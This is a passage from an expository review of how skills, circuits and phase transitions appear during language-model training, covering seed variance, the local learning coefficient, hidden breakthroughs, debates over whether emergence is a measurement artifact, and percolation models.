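Comparing models reveals little if two runs of the same model can differ as much. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *PolyPythias* by training Pythia models with new random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the training text. Including the original models, this gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

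Most runs developed similarly. Scores began to move away from chance around step 1,000, and by about step 10,000 the models' internal activity carried most of the information about grammar and meaning that it would eventually carry. The researchers measured this information throughout training with small classifiers, and the results for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. However, all the runs used the same schedule for the size of the training steps, and one measure of internal change roughly followed that schedule. Some of the agreement in timing may therefore come from the schedule rather than the skills.

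The models agreed much less about individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between runs that differed only in their seed, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong answers. So two models can reach the same accuracy at the same time while getting different questions right.

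In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Statistics of the weights had begun to look unusual long before accuracy fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably.

Average accuracy can also be stable across runs while a particular skill varies widely. In Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia runs, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at different points in training. Averaging accuracy over hundreds of varied questions would probably hide a difference like that. The typical order of skills may be a good guide to which skills a run will learn early or late, but not to exactly when it will learn each one.

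### The order of internal parts

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for a regular order inside the models instead of in their test scores. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they traced circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their tasks included completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

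In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the task with John and Mary. Interventions on the models' activity confirmed that these kinds of head belonged to the circuits for the tasks. This is better evidence than the order in which test scores improve, because it connects the timing to parts the model uses. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the heads had formed later or not at all.

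Larger models did not always learn these tasks sooner. On the task with John and Mary, models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion were about as slow as one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit on how quickly the necessary heads can form, regardless of model size. They also found that individual heads could lose their role later in training while the overall method stayed the same, much as Xu found for induction heads.

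Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed smaller units called features, which are patterns of activity in a model that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used a crosscoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's activity at many checkpoints into a shared set of features. This showed when each feature appeared and how strong it was at each of 32 checkpoints. They studied one middle layer in each of two Pythia models.

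Most features that formed during training began forming around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for induction and for wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues note that this order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But Pythia's induction heads form within the first few thousand steps, much earlier than the induction features, so the features don't show when the circuit itself formed.

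More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of each feature's peak. Complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer within a single task, choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features that recognise plural nouns formed before features that recognise the phrase between the noun and its verb.

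Features can also keep changing after a skill seems complete. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used the same kind of method on a Pythia model with a billion weights. Early features detected particular tokens, and later ones detected whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had stopped improving.

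## What does developmental interpretability add to the loss curve?

Researchers who follow a skill or circuit through training usually have to choose it beforehand, so they can miss changes they didn't think to measure. Developmental interpretability, a research programme that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues set out in 2023, tries to detect changes first and explain them afterwards. They modelled it on embryology. Biologists learn how a body works partly by watching its organs form, and the programme studies a network by watching its internal structure form.

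The working hypothesis of developmental interpretability is that much of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, which are fast changes in behaviour or internal structure over a short stretch of training. The founders claimed only that enough of the structure forms this way to make transitions useful for organising the study of networks. If they are right, a list of a network's transitions would show roughly what parts it has and when each formed. The loss curve can't provide this list because it averages over all the text, so a transition that affects few tokens barely changes it.

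### The local learning coefficient

The programme's main tool comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory covers models, including neural networks, in which many different weights produce the same outputs. In the product model of a skill, for example, doubling one component's strength and halving another's leaves performance unchanged.

The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how tightly the loss restricts the weights around a solution. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

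V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Suppose the loss rises as w² when a single weight w moves away from its best value. Dividing ε by 100 divides the allowed range of w by 10, so this weight contributes ½ to λ. If the loss rises only as w⁴, the range shrinks by a factor of about 3 and the weight contributes ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has a λ of 1.

A loss of 100w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ also has a λ of 1, although it is much steeper in one direction. The coefficient is more like a count of the directions that matter than a measure of steepness. A high value means a complex solution, and a low value means that the network's weights could change in many ways without raising the loss. Researchers call the loss surface around such a network degenerate.

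### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Watanabe's central result is about Bayesian learning, which doesn't train a single network. It gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. After n examples, the total probability of the settings around a given solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the solution's free energy. Leaving out smaller terms,

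F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average loss. The solution with the lowest free energy gets almost all of the probability.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50. After 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 835, so the simple solution is far more probable. After 100,000 examples, they are about 50,115 and 49,576, so the complex solution is more probable. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to log n, so with enough data a small advantage in loss outweighs a large difference in complexity.

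The switch is also sudden. The two solutions are equally probable at about 42,600 examples, and near that point, about 500 more examples turn odds of ten to one in favour of the simple solution into ten to one against it. *Patterning* points out that if two solutions have the same loss, the coefficient alone determines which one Bayesian learning favours. A move to a simpler solution is therefore possible too.

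Gradient descent moves one network through the space of weights step by step, whereas Bayesian probability can shift between distant solutions without passing through the weights between them. The n in the formula also counts examples, not training steps. The programme's founders conjectured that most transitions seen in training are nevertheless transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the same loss surface shapes both gradient descent and the Bayesian probabilities.

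Support for this conjecture is limited. An earlier study of small autoencoders (networks that compress and then reconstruct their input) found rapid transitions in both kinds of learning. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a noisy variant of gradient descent should drift towards more degenerate solutions, but the theory doesn't cover networks with non-analytic activations such as ReLU. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics can also explain a series of sudden drops in the loss without Bayesian learning.

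Even where the Bayesian result applies, it doesn't make the simple solution a prerequisite of the complex one. In the example, the complex solution wins because its loss is lower, and it would win even if the simple solution didn't exist.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from a checkpoint and take many small steps, each of which combines a move downhill on a random batch of data, some random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

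estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

β sets the strength of the loss relative to the noise. Along a direction where the loss rises as w², the loss at the wandering weight averages 1/(2nβ) above the minimum. The steepness of the valley doesn't change this average, because a steeper valley keeps the weight closer to the bottom. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, the right contribution for that direction.

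The definition of λ assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss. A network partway through training is not, so the weights could move to a solution with lower loss during sampling. Researchers have found that the estimates are stable if the weights are pulled strongly enough towards their starting point, but they have no theory that explains why. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that the sampling is not guaranteed to converge to the right value and that tuning it can take a lot of computation.

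### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of two small networks. They divided each run into stages wherever λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the network that matched each stage.

One network was a language model with two attention layers, no neuron blocks and about 3 million weights. Estimating λ at all its checkpoints took about 200 hours on a GPU. The figures for the changes in loss and λ come from the first version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

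| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | To use position, and to complete common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | To attend to the previous token (this continued in the next stage) |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | To continue repeated patterns, using induction heads |
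| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The loss curve doesn't clearly show the boundaries between these stages. Each stage except the last matches a change that researchers can interpret, and their order resembles what Olsson and colleagues found when they compared fully trained models with different numbers of layers.

The other network, with about 50,000 weights, had to work out a hidden linear rule from noisy examples in its input and apply it to a new case. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict close to zero every time, which is the best guess for a network that ignores the examples. By step 40,000, it had learned to use the examples. During the next two stages, which lasted until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The loss clearly shows only the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps.

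The estimate of λ fell markedly during those two later stages, while many weights in the network's final normalisation layer, which rescales its internal activity, shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the shrinkage explains part of the fall, because a network that barely uses some of its dimensions is less sensitive to many of its weights. Simpler measures of the steepness of the loss surface revealed only one of the four boundaries in this network.

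Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds. The first four stages of the language model appeared in every run, although the final one split into two or three parts in three of the runs. All five stages of the other network appeared in every run.

The stages are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single run, but their exact boundaries are less certain because they depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, how much the researchers smooth the curve, whether they measure training time on a logarithmic scale, and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. The researchers also looked for matching changes only after they knew where the boundaries were. A network is usually learning several things at once, so finding some change in most stages isn't very surprising.

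### Looking inside a stage

The coefficient for a whole network can show that something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* estimated it for one head at a time in the same language model, by varying only that head's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that heads with similar functions had similar coefficient curves during training. Researchers didn't have to specify those functions in advance.

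This led to the discovery of a group of heads that memorise common combinations of tokens, including ones with gaps between the tokens. These heads had higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple rule such as induction or bracket matching. A head's coefficient therefore seems to reflect more how much the head has memorised than how important the head is to a skill.

The method can also estimate the coefficient on a chosen type of text. Disturbing the second layer's memorising heads raised the loss on computer code much less than disturbing its induction heads did.

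Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used a related measure to map the model's development. They made small random changes to a head's weights and checked whether the changes that made predictions worse overall also made a particular token less likely. If they did, the head probably helps to predict that token. Repeating this for all 16 heads gives each token 16 numbers, called susceptibilities. They then drew a flat map on which tokens with similar numbers are close together.

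Early in training, the map was a long thin shape with different kinds of tokens mixed together. By the end, it had separate bands for word beginnings, word endings, numbers and repeated patterns. The band for repeated patterns became clearly separate between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed. Runs with four different seeds produced very similar maps, even though different heads did the same jobs in different runs.

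The map also showed a structure the researchers hadn't been looking for, made up of spaces that came after other spaces. These had started to split off from the main shape by step 9,000. At the end of training they formed a fin, and spaces that followed longer runs of spaces were generally farther out. This suggests that the model had learned to count spaces, although Wang and colleagues don't know how it does so. Their tokeniser makes spaces unusually common, so another model might not develop the same structure.

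### Sudden changes under a smooth average

As in the quantization model, a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by splitting the loss both by example and by direction of movement in the weights. Splitting by example alone isn't enough, because getting one example right may take several skills that the network learns at different times.

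Their method, POLCA, starts by choosing directions in which the loss surface curves strongly at some point in training. Let b be one of these directions, x an example and Δw the change in the weights between two checkpoints. The part of the change in the loss on x that comes from movement along b is approximately

(b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δw)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient for that example alone. The method adds a small correction for curvature. Summing these contributions over training gives a separate loss curve for each example in each direction. A program then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that those examples depend on the same skill.

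The researchers first tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves recovered the four digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. At most 51% of the digits in any relevant group involved a carry, which is close to the base rates of about 45% for tens digits and nearly 50% for hundreds digits. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in one group involved a carry, and that group contained about three quarters of the carries that the method had assigned to groups.

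Kangaslahti and colleagues call a change a hidden breakthrough if it begins after the average loss has flattened, which happened at about step 1,000 in this experiment. Hidden breakthroughs occurred in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. With random directions, the method could still find a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of the groups had hidden breakthroughs.

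The 35.5% is the share of groups with late bends, and it doesn't measure how abrupt those bends were. The researchers date a breakthrough to the point where the curve bends most sharply, and even a slowly changing curve has such a point. A sudden fall in loss along one direction also need not mean a sudden gain in ability. If the loss on an example falls by 0.3 along one direction and rises by 0.2 along the others, it falls by only 0.1 overall. The ordinary loss on the carry examples was much smoother than the POLCA curves.

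The researchers also applied the method to a model with 40 million weights that they had trained on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups had sudden changes in their POLCA curves but smooth ordinary loss curves. When the researchers grouped the same text by ordinary loss, they found breakthroughs only very early in training.

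These results give some support to the hypothesis that networks learn many things in sudden steps that the average loss hides. They come from two small models with closely spaced checkpoints, and the method would be expensive to use on a large one. They also don't show that one hidden breakthrough depends on another. A researcher could test for dependence by preventing the weights from moving in the direction associated with one breakthrough and seeing which later skills still develop.

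### Do the estimates work in larger models?

In larger models, where the true value of λ is unknown, researchers have two ways to check their estimates. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates with how far Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights could be compressed. If the loss restricts a network's weights only loosely, storing them less precisely should do little harm. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, and when the compression used fewer bits for each weight, the relationship was close to a straight line over much of training.

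This supports using the estimates as a rough measure of a model's overall complexity, but it doesn't show that they can reveal when a particular skill forms.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this more directly by studying how Pythia's billion-weight model learns to close nested brackets of several types in the right order. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 heads and neuron blocks that do the task. They then measured the loss surface around each of the model's 144 heads and neuron blocks at all 154 checkpoints, and compared these measurements with the effect of removing each head or block.

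The usual sampling method moved each weight in this model by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the loss surface near the trained network. Pulling the weights more strongly back toward their trained values preserved the predictions, but the result then depended almost entirely on the pull rather than on the loss. Ji and colleagues instead restricted their measurements to weight changes that left the predictions nearly the same.

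At the final checkpoint, parts with higher estimates of λ tended to matter more for the task, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16, although the researchers had not identified the circuit on that kind of text.

The results over the course of training are less encouraging. Changes in the average steepness of the loss surface around a part had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in that part's importance, and 0.50 with changes in the median importance of all 144 parts. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model.

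A count of the restricted directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each part. Changes in this count had a typical correlation of 0.40 with changes in the part's own importance and only 0.13 with the median. But for the 26 parts of the circuit, the correlation with their own importance was only 0.09. Those parts became more important mainly by having a stronger effect in directions that the loss already restricted. This kind of strengthening doesn't change λ, which is the same for w² and 100w². The coefficient may therefore miss much of a circuit's growth once its basic structure exists.

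The usual sampling method may still be useful as an indicator, even if it doesn't measure what the theory defines. Its estimates partly followed how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket (a correlation of 0.46), while none of the more careful measures did. The study covers one model and one artificial task. The model learned this task gradually and got only about 60% of the closing brackets right at the end, so the study doesn't test whether the estimates can detect a sudden gain.

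### Does one stage need the one before it?

None of these studies removed or delayed one stage to see what happened to the next. Even the link between λ and the network's structure is a correlation so far, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

Frequency alone may explain the order of the language model's early stages, as it may for the broad phases that Michaelov and colleagues found. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes a similar order in a transformer trained on an artificial language. The transformer first used pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and later the deeper structure of the sequence. Because the researchers control all the statistics of this language, they could in principle change how common each pattern is and see whether the order changes.

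There is a better case that the induction circuit depends on the use of position. A first-layer head in this model can't reliably attend to the previous token without positional information. When Hoogland and colleagues removed that information, performance suffered only from the second stage onwards, so that is when the model started to use it. Positional information is therefore very likely a prerequisite by mechanism of the induction circuit. But the model also learned common sequences of tokens in the second stage, and nothing suggests that the circuit needed those, so a single stage can contain both a prerequisite and an unrelated skill.

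One signal in this model did come well before the transition. From about step 2,000, the future induction heads in the second layer became increasingly sensitive to the output of the first-layer heads that would later attend to the previous token. The induction heads' attention patterns and the model's in-context learning changed mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000, thousands of steps after this connection began to form.

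Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which a model formed the attention circuits for recalling facts during a plateau and its factual knowledge then improved rapidly. In both cases, the researchers identified the relevant parts after those parts had formed, then looked back at earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the language model at step 2,000 would not have known which of the 64 pairs of first- and second-layer heads to watch.

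The coefficient doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to choose a head. But the method for finding stages fits a smooth curve to the estimates from the whole run, so each boundary depends partly on what happens after it. A fall in λ is also not a reliable warning of a new ability. λ fell just before the language model's induction heads appeared, but it fell much more strikingly in the network that learned linear rules, and that fall was followed by worse performance on unusual inputs rather than a new ability. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have not yet shown that they can use the coefficient to predict a transition before it happens.

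## Can steady progress on the parts produce a sudden gain on the whole?

A score can jump even if nothing inside the network changes abruptly. Suppose that a task needs n steps, that the network gets each step right with probability p, and that a mistake on one step makes mistakes on the others neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting the whole task right is then pⁿ. For a task with ten steps:

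| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds less than 11 percentage points to the final score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 is a smaller improvement per step but adds about 80 points. Someone who saw only the final score would see a long flat stretch and then a steep rise.

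In the product model of gradients, weak parts slow down each other's learning. Here they don't affect each other's learning at all, and the multiplication happens only in the score. (The same arithmetic makes the composite tasks of Liu and colleagues cross an 80% threshold later than their components.)

Real mistakes are rarely independent. A model that gets all ten steps right on 80% of problems and every step wrong on the rest has a p of 0.8, but it solves 80% of the problems rather than the 11% expected if mistakes were independent. If mistakes cluster on hard problems, the score rises less steeply than pⁿ.

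### Combining shape, colour and size

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small, giving eight combinations. The training images covered only four: the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. The researchers then asked the model to generate the other four. Three of these differ from the nearest training combination in one property, and the small blue triangle differs in two.

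The model drew rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but it made most things red until about the tenth. Around the 20th pass, it learned the combinations that differed from the training images by one property. The small blue triangle came last, and the model learned it suddenly around the 40th pass. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned the combinations closest to the training images first. The pattern held only partly for photographs of faces, where the model learned one new combination before it had mastered the training ones.

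Okawa and colleagues scored each image with three classifiers, one for each property, and multiplied the probabilities they gave to the requested values. For the small blue triangle, this product rose suddenly, while a score that added the three results rose smoothly. They hypothesize that abilities combine like a logical AND, meaning that the model needs all of them at once and a single weak one spoils the result. This may partly explain sudden gains in large models.

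The experiment is a weaker example of pⁿ than it looks. Colour was the bottleneck until late in training, well after the model could draw the right shapes and sizes. Once two of three factors are close to 1, the product is almost equal to the third, so the jump mainly reflects the model learning colour late.

Okawa and colleagues also offer a toy model of the timing. At each step, the network has a fixed chance q of learning each of n abilities, and it never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

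(1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)ⁿ

If q is 1%, this probability reaches one half after 69 steps for one ability, 269 steps for ten and 495 steps for a hundred. The wait grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 219 steps for one ability and 296 for ten, so the rise doesn't get faster. Needing more abilities mainly adds a flat stretch at the start, which makes the later rise look more sudden.

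### A fact about the ability or about the scoring?

In the same year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the formula to argue that many of the jumps Wei and colleagues and others had reported came from the scoring. They start from the observation that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so an answer of n tokens is entirely right with a probability of about

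e^(−n × loss) = pⁿ

A researcher who instead counts the incorrect tokens gets about n(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises. The model's answers are the same under both measures.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the larger sizes, while the token edit distance (the number of tokens to change, add or remove to correct the answer) fell smoothly as size increased.

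Small tests also made the flat part of the curve look flatter than it was. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the jumps previously identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also created jumps on purpose. Small transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily with size, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row without a mistake.

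Multiple choice needs a different explanation, because there is only one answer to get right. The score on a question switches from 0 to 1 when the model gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one, even if the probabilities change slowly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, add that predicting such a score also requires predicting the probability the model will give each wrong option.

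For tasks with several steps, Okawa and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues use the same formula, and both compare a product that jumps with a sum that rises smoothly. Okawa and colleagues consider the smooth curve misleading, while Schaeffer and colleagues call the jump a mirage. They disagree about which curve measures the ability, but not necessarily about anything inside the network.

The answer depends on whether partial success is useful. A translation with nine of ten sentences right is nearly as useful as a perfect one, so a sudden rise in the share of perfect translations isn't very important. But nine correct digits of a ten-digit code don't open a safe. A model that guesses such codes suddenly gains the ability to open safes, even if it improves steadily on each digit.

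Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, by contrast, points out that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. That is a good reason to use partial credit when studying how a model learns, but it doesn't make 376 useful to someone who needs the sum.

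Partial credit can also be misleading. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they have the same token edit distance, but 22 is off by one and 11 by ten. A smooth curve therefore does not prove progress towards the skill. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) notes that for many real tasks we may not know how to divide the work into steps until the task has been solved. Progress on such tasks may be steady without anyone knowing how to measure it.

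### Abilities that also appear abruptly under continuous measures

Scoring can't be the whole explanation for jumps, because some remain when researchers use a continuous measure. Singh and colleagues' network had to produce only a single label, and its loss, which is continuous, still fell suddenly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such cases in larger models. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on at least 2.5 trillion tokens each, and tested the checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. Scores improved from the beginning on eight sets. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2.

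For the exam questions, the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities and which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, a Google model. The score improved before the threshold, but it only approached 0.75, which a model gets by giving all four options the same probability and which requires no knowledge of the subject. A smoothly improving Brier score can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing.

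The scores in Du and colleagues' study rose gradually after the threshold, so they are better evidence of a definite starting point than of a sudden gain. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the study's mixture of training text, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

Zhao and colleagues found sharper differences between runs. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs split into those that could add 40-digit numbers and those that couldn't. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token of each answer, a measure that is continuous but still depends on the weakest step.

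They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored at least 25%, while others stayed near zero. The copies' losses also fell into two groups. With only 5% exam questions, almost every copy failed to learn the format, and with more than 20%, they all learned it.

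Scores that fall before they rise are also hard to explain with pⁿ, because pⁿ cannot fall while p is rising. Wei mentions tasks on which scores fell as models got larger and then jumped. Barez and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. They add that researchers still can't tell in general which jumps reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

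### Percolation

The formula pⁿ gives a steep curve but no true threshold, since any increase in p raises the score a little. Lubana and colleagues propose a mechanism with a true threshold. They trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities (such as people and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. An entity can have only properties from its own class. The language linked each entity to a random 15% of the properties in its class, so the network had to infer that the others were valid too.

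Suppose the training text contains a man who walks, a man who is stoic and a lawyer who walks. The network could infer that a lawyer can be stoic, because a chain of known pairs links "lawyer" to "walk", "walk" to "man" and "man" to "stoic". If only telephones ring in the text, no chain links "lawyer" to "ring".

Now draw every pair in the training text as a link between an entity and a property. With few links, the graph consists of many small clusters, and the network can infer very little. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the probability that any given pair has a link. Each entity then has about pK links to properties, and each of these properties has about pE links to entities. Two steps along the links therefore lead from one entity to about p²EK others. If this number is below 1, chains soon die out, and if it is above 1, they can spread through much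 of the graph. The threshold is at

p = 1/√(EK)

There are EK possible pairs, so a large cluster appears once the graph has about √(EK) links, or roughly 4,000 for this language. Physicists call this percolation, and it is a phase transition in the strict sense. However, the cluster grows from zero in proportion to the distance past the threshold, so the curve of its size bends sharply there but doesn't jump.

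If the number of links grows in proportion to training time, the network should begin to generalise at a time proportional to √(EK), where E is the number of entities and K is the number of properties. The researchers tested the dependence on K by changing the number of properties and keeping the number of entities fixed. The time of the transition grew in proportion to √K, so four times as many properties would double it. The average probability that the network gave to valid properties shifted in the same way. That measure is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the result.

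The theory worked less well for unscrambling, a task in which the network puts shuffled words into a valid order. For sentences that describe an entity's properties, the time to reach the transition grew in proportion to K^1.5, where K is the number of properties, so four times as many properties would take eight times as long. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose from 1.5 to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either exponent, but they suspect that the network also needs time to learn a procedure for unscrambling.

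The theory assumes that the network reasons along chains of links. The main evidence for this is the match with √K, but other mechanisms could also produce a square root. The theory predicts how the transition shifts when the language changes, but not the training step at which it happens.

The same network showed earlier transitions that didn't involve percolation. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, just as its grammar reached its best level, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it improved at both unscrambling sentences and writing sentences with given words. Lubana and colleagues argue that we should call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve together because the network has learned a structure they share. This test helps rule out quirks of a single measure, but it doesn't show that the network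 needed the grammar first, because a network can learn one skill only after another even when the two are independent.

### Skills with prerequisites on several levels

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) builds prerequisites into a similar graph. Skills are arranged in levels, and a model acquires a skill only if it has all the skill's prerequisites on the level below and has learned at least one related concept from its training text. Two skills on the same level become linked when they occur together often enough in the text and the model has all the prerequisites of both. The model can then combine any skills connected by a chain of links.

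On a level with S skills, a large cluster appears when the probability of a link passes 1/S, which means that each skill has one link on average. If c is the average number of links, the share γ of skills in the large cluster satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

A task that needs m of these skills succeeds if all of them are in the cluster, so its accuracy is at least γᵐ. This has the same form as pⁿ, but γ is exactly zero until the graph reaches its threshold. For a task that needs five skills:

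| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large cluster | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

Prerequisites delay progress on the higher levels. Suppose each skill has three prerequisites on the level below, so that a link between two skills requires six. The chance that all six are in the lower level's large cluster is about 1.6% when the cluster contains half of that level's skills, and 53% when it contains 90%. A level can therefore stay below its threshold until the level beneath it is nearly complete, then cross the threshold quickly.

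Most real tasks probably need skills from several levels, so accuracy on them is an average of many steep curves and can rise smoothly. If the necessary skills are concentrated on a few levels that are far apart, accuracy rises, reaches a plateau and rises again. Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may mean another sudden gain is to come as models grow.

The theory's curves come from numerical examples rather than trained models, and its dependency order follows from the rules it assumes. It therefore shows what prerequisites could do but isn't evidence that language models have them. It also makes the doubtful assumption that if a model can combine skill A with B and B with C, it can combine A with C. The models Balesni and colleagues tested had learned pairs of facts linked by a shared entity but couldn't combine them without writing out the middle step.

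### Linking facts

Sometimes one missing fact is enough to prevent a whole group of inferences. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied this in simple linear networks that place every entity at a point and treat every relation as a fixed displacement. We can think of a town where the relations are "one block north", "one block east" and "diagonally across a block". The names mean nothing to the network, so it has to discover from examples that a diagonal step equals a step north plus a step east:

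diagonal = north + east

The training data contains only some of the true facts, and the test asks about the rest. Every fact is a linear equation, and together the equations determine how fast the network learns the rule. In a network with one layer, the error in the rule at time t is a sum of independent parts:

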